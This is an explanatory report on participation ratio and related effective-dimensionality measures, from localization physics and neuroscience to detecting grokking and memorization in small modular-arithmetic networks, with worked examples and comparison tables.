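# Participation ratio and effective dimensionality as measures of hidden change inside neural networks

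## What the participation ratio measures and why it was taken into neural network research

The participation ratio estimates how many members of a group carry most of some total. It is calculated from non-negative quantities, such as each atom's share of a vibration in a solid, by dividing the square of their sum by the sum of their squares. Ten equal quantities give 10. If one of the ten holds everything, the result is 1, and other uneven divisions give values in between, usually not whole numbers. Physicists devised the measure to describe waves trapped in disordered materials. Neuroscientists later applied it to brain activity, and machine learning researchers now apply it to artificial neural networks, hoping to detect changes that the usual measures of performance don't show.

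The usual measures of a neural network's training are accuracy and loss, a score of how wrong the network's outputs are. The network passes its input through layers of simple units, and matrices of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what each layer does. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Because loss and accuracy describe only outputs, both can stay flat while the network changes how it arrives at its answers. To detect such changes, researchers save copies of the weights at intervals (checkpoints), run a fixed set of inputs through each copy, and record the activations, which are the numbers the units produce. A layer of 1,000 units and a set of 10,000 inputs yield ten million activations per checkpoint. Researchers want to know whether a single number that is easy to compute from these activations can reveal a reorganization inside the network.

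Grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data, is the standard example of a change that training curves don't show. The usual task for producing it is modular addition. Given two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, the network must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. With p = 12, as on a clock, 9 plus 5 gives 2. With p = 113, there are 12,769 possible pairs. A researcher trains a small network on perhaps a third of them and keeps the rest for testing. The network soon answers every training pair correctly but does badly on the others, which means it has memorized the training pairs. Under suitable settings, accuracy on the unseen pairs climbs to nearly 100% after many more training steps. The grokking onset is the step at which test accuracy first crosses a chosen threshold, which varies between researchers. For most of the time before the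 onset, training accuracy is already perfect, so it doesn't show that the network is still changing.

The same gap between performance and inner structure appears in other tasks. In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, Ratzon and Barak (2025) trained networks to predict where a move along a line of positions would lead. Infinitely many weight settings solve this task perfectly. Some only memorize which output goes with which input, while others recover the line, and training error alone does not distinguish the two kinds. The participation ratio of the last hidden layer did, dropping once the longest move in the training data was large enough. The length required grew in proportion to the number of positions on the line. This result is encouraging, but it comes from comparing networks trained on different versions of the task, so it does not show whether the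 participation ratio would track a change inside one network over time.

### A count of atoms

In a perfect crystal, an electron's wave extends through the whole material. In 1958 the physicist P. W. Anderson proposed that enough randomness in the material can trap the wave in a small part of it. This effect, called Anderson localization, also occurs with light and sound. A trapped wave fades gradually with distance, so any rule for deciding which atoms it covers needs an arbitrary cut-off.

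Bell and Dean (1970), in *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica*, faced the problem in glass. They computed the vibrations of model networks of silica and found them on the whole less extended than the vibrations of perfect crystals, with the tightest confinement at high frequencies and near the edges of the frequency bands. Horváth and Markoš (2022), in *Low-Dimensional Life of Critical Anderson Electron*, credit this work with the count that physicists still use. Let pᵢ be the share of the wave at site i, which is the squared amplitude there, scaled so that the shares add up to 1. Then

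IPR = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²  and  PR = 1 / IPR.

IPR stands for inverse participation ratio. Because the shares sum to 1, this PR equals the one above, the square of the sum divided by the sum of the squares.

A state spread equally over 4 of 100 sites has a share of 0.25 on each of the four and zero on the other 96. Its IPR is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and its PR is 4. If the four shares are instead 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the IPR rises to 0.52 and the PR falls to about 1.9, although the wave still occupies four sites, because squaring gives large shares more weight. Even a wave that fills the entire material can have a PR below the total number of sites. For example, a sine wave on N sites has a PR of 2N/3, a special case that appears in *Localized and delocalized modes on random geometric graphs in 1D* (2025).

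Papers use the name "participation ratio" for different quantities, so their values may not be directly comparable. Some physicists divide the count by N, as in *Structural, mechanical, and vibrational properties of particulate physical gels* (2021), to get the fraction of particles that take part. For the state on 4 of 100 sites, this gives 0.04, whereas *On the Decay of Localized Vibrational States in Glasses* would report 4.

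Physicists also rarely rely on a single value, because a PR of 50 in a sample of 100 sites could come from either an extended or a localized wave. Murphy, Wortis and Atkinson (2010), in *Generalized Inverse Participation Ratio as a Possible Measure of Localization*, describe the standard procedure, which is to enlarge the system and track how the IPR changes. The IPR of an extended wave falls in inverse proportion to the number of sites, while that of a localized wave levels off at a constant.

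Even in physics, the participation ratio only loosely describes how many sites carry most of the wave. When a wave has a few strong peaks and a long faint tail, much of the total can lie outside the sites that the ratio counts. Horváth and Markoš simulated electrons in three-dimensional lattices at the exact amount of disorder where trapping sets in. They took the sites with the largest shares of the wave, as many as the participation ratio indicated, and calculated the chance of finding the electron there. That chance fell as the lattice grew, and it may go to zero in an infinite lattice.

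### From entries to eigenvalues

Neuroscientists took over the formula but put different numbers into it. The activity of N neurons at one moment is a list of N firing rates, which one can picture as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. As activity changes, the point moves and leaves a cloud of positions behind it. The covariance matrix summarizes the shape of the cloud: its entry for neurons i and j records how far the two rise and fall together around their averages. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions through the cloud, and the eigenvalue that belongs to each is the variance along it, that is, how widely the cloud spreads that way. Two neurons that always fire in proportion produce a cloud in the shape of a line, with one positive eigenvalue and one of zero. (Singular values are the corresponding numbers for a matrix that need not be square or symmetric, such as a weight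 matrix. The covariance eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the mean-subtracted table of activity, up to a constant factor.)

In *Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Abbott, Rajan and Sompolinsky (2009) divided each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues, squared the results, and took one over the sum of those squares. This is Bell and Dean's count with directions in place of atoms. They named it N_eff, the effective number of principal components (the eigenvector directions, ordered by variance), and noted that n components with equal variance give exactly n. The matrix in that paper is computed without subtracting the average firing rates, so a large constant firing rate appears as a direction of its own and can outweigh the others. *Inferring Stimulus Selectivity from the Spatial Structure of Neural Network Dynamics*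 (Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky, 2010) subtracts the averages.

They simulated a network of 1,000 neurons with random connections, which produces chaotic activity without any input once the connections are strong enough. N_eff rose as the connections grew stronger, but stayed near 2% of the number of neurons even when they were strongest. A strong enough rhythmic input eliminated the chaos and reduced the activity to a loop in roughly two dimensions. The connections stayed the same, so the change in N_eff reflected a change in the network's activity, not its wiring. In a trained network, too, new inputs can change N_eff as easily as new weights can.

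The older name came with the formula in Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*. With eigenvalues μ₁ to μ_M for M recorded neurons,

PR = (μ₁ + … + μ_M)² / (μ₁² + … + μ_M²).

The participation ratio (PR) runs from 1, when all variance lies along one direction, to M, the number of directions, when variance is spread equally among them. Gao and colleagues say that for many uneven spectra, the PR roughly equals the number of directions needed to explain 80% of the variance. They calculated it for recordings from the motor cortex of two monkeys reaching towards eight targets, averaged over repeated trials. The PR was 7.1 for 109 neurons in one monkey and 4.6 for 42 neurons in the other.

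Gao and colleagues argue that these values are low because the task was simple, not because the brain keeps its activity simple. They prove that the PR cannot exceed a quantity they call neural task complexity, which depends on the range of conditions in an experiment relative to how far conditions must differ before the activity changes appreciably. For the first monkey, a reach lasted 600 milliseconds, and activity changed appreciably over about 126 milliseconds and, across reach directions, over about 1.82 radians. The bound is then 4 × 600 / (126 × 1.82), or about 10.5. For the second monkey it is 8.6. The measured values of 7.1 and 4.6 are fairly high when compared with these bounds instead of the number of neurons. For a finite list of stimuli, the bound is the number of stimuli. In artificial networks too, a low PR may reflect the inputs that a researcher chose, so two checkpoints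 are comparable only if both received the same inputs.

The eigenvalue version has since become routine. Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba (2025), in *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks*, call it one of the most common tools for quantifying dimension. Part of its appeal is that it is easy to compute. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the variances on the covariance matrix's diagonal, and the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the matrix's squared entries, so the ratio can be calculated without finding the eigenvalues.

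That shortcut also shows how strongly weak correlations affect the PR. Suppose 1,000 units each have variance 1. If they are uncorrelated, the PR is 1,000. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in a plot of any two of them, the PR is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.01), or about 91. One shared direction now holds a tenth of the variance and the remaining 999 divide the rest equally, so explaining 80% of the total variance would take 778 directions. The 80% rule fails badly here because it is a rule of thumb for smoothly declining spectra, and this spectrum has a single dominant direction.

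### Two measurements under one name

A participation ratio of entries and a participation ratio of eigenvalues can give opposite answers about the same network. If 100 units always rise and fall together by the same amount, their activity lies along a line, so the eigenvalue ratio is 1. The direction of that line has equal entries for all 100 units, so the entry ratio is 100. If instead exactly one of the 100 units is active at any moment, each equally often, every snapshot has an entry ratio of 1, while the eigenvalue ratio is 99 (subtracting the mean removes one direction). A statement that "the participation ratio fell" is therefore meaningless unless the writer specifies whether it was computed from entries or eigenvalues.

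The two versions also respond differently to the basis, the set of axes used to write a vector. These axes can be individual neurons, input tokens or Fourier frequencies. The entry count depends on which axes are used. For example, a pure sine wave occupies most sites of a lattice but only one frequency. The eigenvalue count stays the same when the axes are rotated, because rotation does not change the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. Here, PR alone means the eigenvalue version with the mean subtracted, and IPR means the entry version in a stated basis. Related measures such as the effective rank use the same kind of spectrum but weight it differently.

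### What a reliable signal must do

To say that such a number reliably shows reorganization is to claim three things, and each can fail separately.

**The PR should change when the network's internals change.** Rotation doesn't affect the PR, which is a weakness here. A network could replace four directions of activity with four entirely different ones with the same variances, and the PR would still be 4. Rajan and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem. When they changed the frequency of the input, the loop of activity stayed roughly two-dimensional but changed orientation, and they needed a separate measure, the angle between subspaces, to detect it. Testing for sensitivity also requires independent evidence that the network changed. Modular addition is popular partly because researchers can inspect the weights and establish which method of adding a network has learned.

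Scaling all activations equally does not change the participation ratio (PR). Doubling every activation, for example, multiplies every eigenvalue by four, and the factor cancels. Other changes, such as a different choice of inputs, can alter the PR. The proper safeguard is a negative control, a run in which the event of interest does not happen. To study grokking, a researcher might train the same network on the same pairs under settings where it memorizes but never generalizes. If the PR falls there too, its fall in the successful run is not evidence of grokking.

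The participation ratio (PR) is useful if it moves well before the onset of grokking, or if it detects a change that never appears in loss or accuracy. A PR that drops at the same step where test accuracy rises may reflect a real reorganization, but test accuracy already shows that event. An early movement counts only if it is absent from the negative control over the same stretch of training, because many quantities drift steadily while a network trains and so precede any later event.

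## How effective dimensions are counted

The participation ratio (PR) belongs to a family of measures that ecologists call effective numbers. A forest with ten tree species isn't very diverse if one of them accounts for 91% of the trees and the other nine for 1% each. Its effective number of species is the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse, which here is between 1 and 2 by most definitions. According to *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), the ecologist Mark Hill introduced the family in 1973, building on Alfréd Rényi's work on entropy. If p₁ to p_S are the species' shares, the Hill number of order q is

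D_q = (p₁^q + … + p_S^q)^(1/(1 − q)).

The order q sets how much rare species count. Four orders matter here:

- Order 0 is the plain count of species present. For the forest it is 10.
- Order 1 is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), which the formula approaches as q nears 1. For the forest it is 1.65.
- Order 2 is 1 / Σ pᵢ², the participation ratio. For the forest it is 1.21.
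- Infinite order is 1 divided by the largest share. For the forest it is 1.10.

Political scientists use order 2 to count parties, so a parliament split 75 to 25 has 1.6 effective parties. To count dimensions, researchers replace the species proportions with the eigenvalues of the activation covariance, each divided by their sum. Order 0 is then the rank, the number of directions with nonzero variance.

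A Hill number never rises as the order increases. For any spectrum, the rank is therefore at least as large as the exponential entropy, which is at least as large as the PR. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes that the exponential entropy and the PR match if and only if all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal.

The rank is of little use on real activations, because a trace of noise gives every direction some variance. The PR responds gradually. In an example from *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025), several eigenvalues are equal and one of them then shrinks slightly. The rank stays at n, while the PR slips to a value between n − 1 and n. (Both depend on how many samples a researcher collects, which is a separate problem.)

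The choice of order can change the count a great deal. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, analysed the scores of 617,180 Americans on 30 personality traits. The same correlation matrix had 17.47 effective dimensions at order 1, 10.78 at order 2 and 4.44 at infinite order. Del Giudice recommends order 1 for general use and the PR where a cautious estimate is preferable, and considers infinite order too insensitive for most purposes. *BenchScope* (2026), which estimates how many independent signals an AI benchmark provides, also uses the PR out of caution, because an overestimate would make a set of tests look broader than it is.

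### Singular values or their squares

The effective rank is also an exponential entropy, but its original definition takes the shares from singular values instead of eigenvalues. In *The Effective Rank* by Roy and Vetterli (2007), the formula for a matrix with singular values σ₁ to σ_Q is

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + … + σ_Q).

On centred activations, the effective rank uses each direction's share of the total standard deviation, whereas the PR uses its share of the total variance. A direction with a tenth of the largest standard deviation has a hundredth of the largest variance. Weak directions therefore count for more in the effective rank than in the PR, both because the effective rank uses a lower-order entropy and because it does not square the singular values.

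Readers cannot tell from the name "effective rank" alone which version a paper used. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* attributes the eigenvalue version to Roy and Vetterli. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues also compute their effective rank from covariance eigenvalues in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026).

The confusion may come from Roy and Vetterli's worked example, a correlation matrix of four variables. The singular values of a correlation matrix are its eigenvalues, so in that example the formula does operate on variances. If neighbouring variables have a correlation of 0.5 and opposite ones 0.25, the eigenvalues are 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective rank of the correlation matrix is 3.08. The table of measurements behind it is a different matrix, and the same formula gives that table an effective rank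 of 3.72.

RankMe is the effective rank of a matrix of representations, with one row per input. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *RankMe* as a way to judge image networks that learn without labels. Judging such networks normally requires a labelled test set. They use Roy and Vetterli's formula but add a small constant to each share for numerical stability. They tested 110 networks from five training methods on 11 datasets and found that a high RankMe was necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy on later tasks. On a dataset of car photographs, for example, the best network from one of the methods did not have the highest value. They advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same method.

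RankMe does not subtract the mean, so a large constant offset lowers the count. This is another reason not to compare a RankMe value with a centred participation ratio.

Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value:

stable rank = (σ₁² + … + σ_Q²) / σ₁².

The stable rank of centred activations is their total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix, which makes it the infinite-order member of the family. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, give the example of singular values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The rank equals the number of singular values, however many there are, but the stable rank never exceeds 4/3. In matrix theory, this same ratio of total variance to largest eigenvalue is called the "intrinsic dimension" of the covariance matrix. This report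 instead uses that term in its geometric sense, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a surface.

Researchers often compute stable rank on a layer's weight matrix, where it limits how well the layer can suppress noise. Suppose someone adds random noise to the layer's input in proportion to the input's length. Ipsen and Saibaba cite a proof that the ratio of noise to signal in the output is at least the stable rank. Only a layer with a low stable rank can pass on a signal with little noise, and it does so for inputs that line up with its strongest direction. They also cite work linking lower stable rank to better generalization in deep networks and higher stable rank to better performance in recommender systems, so a change in stable rank is neither good nor bad in itself.

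### Two measures, opposite trends

Suppose a network's covariance has eigenvalues (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) at one checkpoint and (3, 3, 3, 1) at a later one. Three equally strong directions have replaced the single strong one, and the number of directions with nonzero variance has fallen from five to four. At the earlier checkpoint, the PR is 8² / (16 + 4) = 3.2. The singular values there are proportional to (2, 1, 1, 1, 1), so the largest has a share of 1/3 and the other four have 1/6 each. The exponential of the entropy of these shares is 4.76.

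| Measure | Computed from | (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (3, 3, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | nonzero values | 5 | 4 |
| Effective rank | singular values | 4.76 | 3.91 |
| Exponential entropy | eigenvalues | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| PR | eigenvalues | 3.20 | 3.57 |
| Stable rank | eigenvalues | 2.00 | 3.33 |

Two studies of this network could correctly report opposite changes in dimensionality during training if one used the effective rank and the other used the PR. The effective rank fell mainly because a direction disappeared, while the PR rose because the remaining variance was spread more evenly. Hill numbers of the eigenvalues fell for orders below about 1.4 and rose for orders above it. A study that reports only one measure would miss one of these changes, so it is safer to publish the eigenvalue spectrum, or at least one measure from each side of that order.

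The disagreement can be much larger when the eigenvalues have a long tail. Recanatesi, Bradde and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent measure of system dimensionality*, consider spectra in which the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−α). For an infinite spectrum with α above 1, the PR is ζ(α)² / ζ(2α), where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. With α = 2, the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the PR approaches 2.5 as more directions are added. The singular values are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. For 1,000 such directions, the effective rank is about 180. The exponential entropy of the eigenvalues is only about 5, so nearly all of the gap comes from squaring the singular values and very little from the change of order.

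The PR and the effective rank often move together on real data. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 language models for metaphors on 12 topics and used an embedding model to turn each response into a vector. When they told the models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, the average PR of the pooled responses rose from 13.8 to 44.8, a factor of 3.2, and the eigenvalue version of the effective rank rose from 43.7 to 120.2, a factor of 2.8.

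Schaeffer and colleagues also found that neither measure reflects how widely the responses spread. By average similarity within each model, "time" was the least diverse of the twelve topics, because most responses compared time to a river. Yet it had the highest PR and the second-highest effective rank. The differences among the river metaphors were small but pointed in many directions, and both measures ignore the overall size of the differences.

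### One angle, many dimensions

Every measure so far counts linear dimensions, but activity can lie on a curved surface. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) distinguishes the intrinsic dimension of such a surface from its embedding dimension, the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, since one angle locates any point on it, and embedding dimension 2.

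The gap can be much wider than that. Imagine a large population of neurons that encodes a single angle, such as the direction an animal is facing. Each neuron has a preferred angle, and its firing falls off on either side in a bell curve of width σ, measured as a fraction of the full circle. The preferred angles are evenly spaced. As the animal turns once around, the population's activity traces a closed curve, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, show that the eigenvalues of this activity, before mean subtraction, are

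λ_p = K exp(−4π²σ²p²), for p = 0, ±1, ±2, …

where K is a constant. The PR follows by approximating the two sums in its formula with Gaussian integrals:

PR ≈ 1 / (σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4 / σ.

If σ is 1% of the circle, or 3.6 degrees, the participation ratio is about 40. Subtracting the mean removes the p = 0 term and lowers the ratio to about 39. If σ is 10% of the circle, the ratio after subtracting the mean is 3.3.

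Narrow tuning has this effect because two angles more than a few widths apart activate entirely different neurons. Their activity vectors are then perpendicular, so the curve keeps turning in new directions. Counting components has the same problem as the PR. By De and Chaudhuri's formula, capturing 95% of the variance at the 1% width takes about 44 components.

Effective dimension grows very quickly with the number of encoded variables. Before mean subtraction, the eigenvalues for two independent angles are products of the single-angle eigenvalues, so the PRs multiply. Two angles at the 1% width therefore give a PR of about 1,600. For a population with broad tuning to eight variables, De and Chaudhuri calculate that capturing 95% of the variance takes more than 600,000 components.

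During training, the PR can rise because of a real internal change even if the network represents no more variables than before. If the units of an artificial network narrowed their tuning from 10% to 1% of the circle, the PR would rise from 3.3 to 39, but the network would still encode one angle.

The PR can also be lower than the intrinsic dimension. Points scattered inside an ellipse need two coordinates, but their PR is only 1.22 if the variance along one axis is nine times the variance along the other. Del Giudice therefore warns against treating effective dimensionality as an approximation to intrinsic dimension, since it can be larger, smaller or equal.

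### Measuring dimension at a chosen scale

A small enough piece of a curve is nearly straight, so the PR of a small neighbourhood should be close to the intrinsic dimension. Recanatesi and colleagues base a measure on this idea. They pick a point, compute the PR of the covariance of all data points within a distance r of it, and average the result over many starting points. They repeat this for different values of r. Once r is large enough to include the whole dataset, the result is the ordinary PR.

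Under a Gaussian approximation, the scale-dependent participation ratio matches the correlation dimension at small distances r. The correlation dimension is an older measure, found by counting the pairs of points within r of each other. The count grows in proportion to r on a line and r² on a surface, and the exponent is the dimension.

Recanatesi and colleagues tested the measure on a slightly noisy spiral in a plane. At the smallest distances the PR was near 2, because the noise scattered points in both directions. At intermediate distances it fell to about 1, the dimension of a curve, and at the largest distances it returned to about 2, because the spiral as a whole fills a plane. The correlation dimension also went from 2 to 1 but then dropped to zero at large distances, where any bounded set of points looks like a single point. In recordings from four regions of the mouse brain, the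 PR varied with distance differently in animals performing a task than in animals at rest.

Other methods estimate the intrinsic dimension without computing a covariance. TwoNN, which *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) introduced, needs only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If points are evenly scattered over a small patch of a d-dimensional surface, the volume within a distance r of a point grows as r^d. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball that extends to the second-nearest, so the chance that the second is more than μ times as far away as the first is μ^(−d). The median ratio of the two distances is therefore 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two and 1.07 in ten.

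To find d, a researcher computes the ratio for every point, sorts the ratios, and records the fraction F at or below each value μ. Plotting −ln(1 − F) against ln μ should give a straight line through the origin with slope d. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) includes a one-line formula for d, which is ln 2 divided by the natural logarithm of the median ratio.

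TwoNN uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. This keeps each patch of data small, which limits errors from curvature and uneven density. In artificial networks, the estimate can be far below the length of the feature vector. *Twins* (2026) reports a TwoNN estimate of about 15 for the features of SigLIP, an image model whose feature vectors have 768 entries.

Relying on a small patch is also TwoNN's main weakness, because noise dominates at the shortest distances. On the noisy spiral, with enough points, TwoNN would give 2 instead of the curve's dimension, 1. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours. The resulting estimators are more robust to noise and can follow the dimension as the distance scale changes, much as the scale-dependent PR does.

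The PR reflects some changes that intrinsic dimension does not. For example, stretching a flat cloud of points along one axis lowers its PR but leaves its intrinsic dimension unchanged. Similarly, if training strengthens one direction and weakens the others without eliminating them, the PR will change, but an ideal estimate of intrinsic dimension will not.

### Does dimensionality explain anything?

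Neuroscientists disagree about how much any of these numbers explain. From the early 2000s, recordings from several brain areas suggested that a few components accounted for most of the activity of dozens or hundreds of neurons. Later recordings of much larger populations in mice suggested that capturing the relevant responses takes nearly as many dimensions as there are neurons. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience’s red herring?*, argues that these findings probably don't conflict, because "dimensionality" has at least three meanings. The ambient dimension is the number of neurons recorded, the embedding dimension is the number of flat directions the activity occupies, and the intrinsic dimension can be lower still. For example, a sheet of paper folded into an origami crane is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. The three-dimensional shape shows where the wings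 are, but reading text on the paper requires unfolding it into a flat sheet.

Perich's main biological example is a recording of more than 100 grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as a rat explores. Their activity occupied a flat space of about six dimensions, and within that space it lay on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface with intrinsic dimension 2. All three numbers are valid, but the torus shape cannot be inferred from them, and Perich considers that shape essential to understanding how the cells work. Perich does not want neuroscientists to abandon these measures, but worries that arguments over whether activity is high- or low-dimensional will distract them from the computation itself.

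The case for the measure is that it can link activity to its causes. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, analysed 26 recording sessions from the visual cortex of mice that were looking at a blank grey screen. Each session covered between 125 and 520 neurons. They use an exact rewriting of the PR for N neurons:

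PR = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)).

Here m is the average covariance between pairs of neurons, s is the standard deviation of those covariances, and v is the standard deviation of the neurons' variances, each divided by the average variance. Among 1,000 neurons with equal variances, correlations that average zero but have a standard deviation of 0.1 reduce the PR to 91, the same value that a uniform correlation of 0.1 gives. A population can therefore have no correlation on average and still have a PR far below its number of neurons.

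Dahmen and colleagues found something close to this. Within periods of steady activity, s made up more than 90% of the sum of s and m. In their theory and simulations, a large s results from strong connections among the neurons themselves. When those connections are strong, small changes in connectivity produce large changes in dimension. According to the theory, certain wiring patterns among two or three cells also shift the PR, and these patterns were common in data on more than 32,000 pairs of neurons from mice and humans. The causal claim rests on the models, but few summary statistics of brain activity have such a specific mechanism to explain them.

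Dahmen and colleagues explain what determines the PR, which answers only part of Perich's objection. Perich also doubts that the PR shows what a network computes. Dahmen and colleagues do cite work on that question, in which high-dimensional activity makes categories easier to separate and low-dimensional activity helps a network generalize to new inputs. That work gives researchers a reason to look for changes in the PR, but they still can't infer the computation from the PR alone, since forty effective dimensions may encode forty variables or one angle.

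The PR varies continuously, which is a practical advantage for comparing checkpoints of one network that Perich's essay does not address. Many methods for estimating intrinsic dimension return whole numbers and so miss gradual change, as Del Giudice points out. Careful wording removes much of the remaining risk of misinterpreting the PR. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) recommends the term "population subspace" for roughly flat activity found by linear projection, and uses explicit criteria to distinguish it from a manifold. By the same standard, a fall in the PR during training means that variance has become concentrated in fewer flat directions. Claiming that the network now represents fewer variables would require separate evidence, such as an estimate of intrinsic dimension or a direct analysis of what the units encode.

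## How the choice of basis changes the reading

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) depends on the axes, so a researcher who uses it must know which basis to look in. The participation ratio (PR) does not change under rotation, so a second measure is needed to detect rotations.

### One cosine in two bases

Consider one neuron in a network that adds numbers modulo p = 97. It has one weight for each of the 97 possible values of the first number. Suppose those weights follow a cosine:

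wₙ = cos(2πkn/97 + φ), for n = 0, 1, …, 96,

where k is a whole number from 1 to 96 that sets the frequency and φ shifts the wave. In the token basis, where each axis stands for one input number, the IPR is the sum of the fourth powers of the weights divided by the square of the sum of their squares. Over complete cycles, cos² averages 1/2 and cos⁴ averages 3/8, so

IPR = (3p/8) / (p/2)² = 3/(2p) ≈ 0.015.

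By comparison, p = 97 independent random weights from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 have an IPR of about 3p/p² = 3/p, or 0.031, because their squares average 1 and their fourth powers average 3. The cosine's IPR is half that, because a Gaussian sample usually has a few entries much larger than the rest and a cosine has none.

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites the 97 weights as 97 coefficients, one per frequency. A real-valued wave of frequency k appears with equal strength at k and 97 − k, so each coefficient holds half of the total and the IPR is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2. Random weights remain spread out. Each of their coefficients has a real and an imaginary part, both Gaussian, and the sum of two squares fluctuates less than a single square, so the IPR is about 2/p, or 0.02.

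| IPR of 97 weights | Cosine | Random Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Token basis | 0.015 | 0.031 |
| Fourier basis | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The neuron's inverse participation ratio (IPR) does not reveal its learned pattern in the token basis, but in the Fourier basis the ratio is about 24 times as high as it is for noise.

Even within the Fourier basis, the score depends on the type of coefficients and the exponent. If a researcher uses separate sine and cosine coefficients instead of complex ones, the same wave scores anywhere from 1/2 to 1, depending on its shift φ. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) defines the IPR by raising each share to a general power r instead of squaring it. A pure wave then scores 2^(1 − r), which is 1/2 for the usual r = 2 but 1/4 for r = 3.

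### Why modular addition calls for the Fourier basis

The reason to look at frequencies comes from a set of weights that solves the task and that a person can write down. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, studied a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. For the numbers n and m and a candidate answer q, the weights of neuron k are

- cos(2πkn/p + aₖ) from the first number,
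- cos(2πkm/p + bₖ) from the second number,
- cos(2πkq/p + cₖ) to the answer q.

The shifts aₖ and bₖ are random, and cₖ = aₖ + bₖ.

The neuron adds its two input cosines and squares the sum. Squaring produces a product of the two cosines, and by a standard identity 2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). One of the resulting terms is cos(2πk(n + m)/p + aₖ + bₖ), a wave that depends on the sum n + m. Multiplying it by the output weight yields, among other terms,

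½ cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p).

The shifts cancel in this term because cₖ = aₖ + bₖ. If q is the correct remainder, the term equals ½ for every neuron and the contributions add up. For any other q, the contributions differ in sign and cancel once all the frequencies are present. For example, when p = 97, 60 + 50 leaves a remainder of 13, so every neuron contributes ½ to the answer 13, while the contributions to 14 sum to zero. The other terms keep a random shift and largely average out when there are many neurons, which is why the constructed solution becomes more accurate as the hidden layer gets wider.

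Gromov then trained the network by two standard methods and found approximately these weights. They were periodic, and aₖ + bₖ − cₖ clustered around zero. The average IPR of the trained weights stayed somewhat below the value for the exact solution, which Gromov attributes to leftover noise. In this setting the IPR has a clear meaning, because it measures how closely each neuron resembles a known solution. (A rise in the IPR does not by itself show generalization, since Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, found that it also rises in networks that never generalize.)

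A small change to the task can change which basis is right. For n² + m² modulo p, Gromov's solution uses input weights of the form cos(2πkn²/p + aₖ), which are cosines in n² rather than n. In the ordinary Fourier basis, each such weight vector spreads over nearly all frequencies, and for p = 97 its IPR is about 0.015, lower than that of random weights. A researcher who reused the Fourier basis from modular addition would wrongly conclude that the input weights had no structure.

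Gromov found no analytic solution for modular multiplication, which the same network also learns, but number theory suggests a basis. When p is prime, every nonzero remainder is a power of one suitable number, so multiplying two remainders means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so their product is 3⁵ = 5. Waves in the exponent could therefore serve as a basis for multiplication, as waves in n do for addition, with zero handled separately.

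### Sorting neurons by their IPR

If the Fourier basis is the right one, neurons with a high IPR should be the ones that do the addition. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) tested this in *To Grok or Not to Grok* by forcing one network to generalize and memorize at the same time. They trained the network, which had 500 hidden neurons, on half of the 9,409 pairs for p = 97 and replaced 35% of the training labels with random ones. No rule predicts a random label, so the network can fit those roughly 1,650 examples only by memorizing them.

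Without any regularization (a penalty or disturbance that discourages memorizing), the network was close to 100% accurate both on the training set, wrong labels included, and on unseen pairs. Accuracy alone could not show whether it used the same neurons to memorize and to generalize. Doshi and colleagues scored each neuron by averaging the Fourier IPRs of its three weight vectors, two from the inputs and one to the outputs. The scores fell into a high group and a low group.

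They then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest-IPR neurons, accuracy on the corrupted examples fell steadily while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. Overall training accuracy levelled off near 65%, the fraction of training labels that were correct. When they started with the highest-IPR neurons, accuracy on unseen pairs fell, but the network kept reproducing the corrupted labels. Because removing neurons is an intervention, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between IPR and accuracy.

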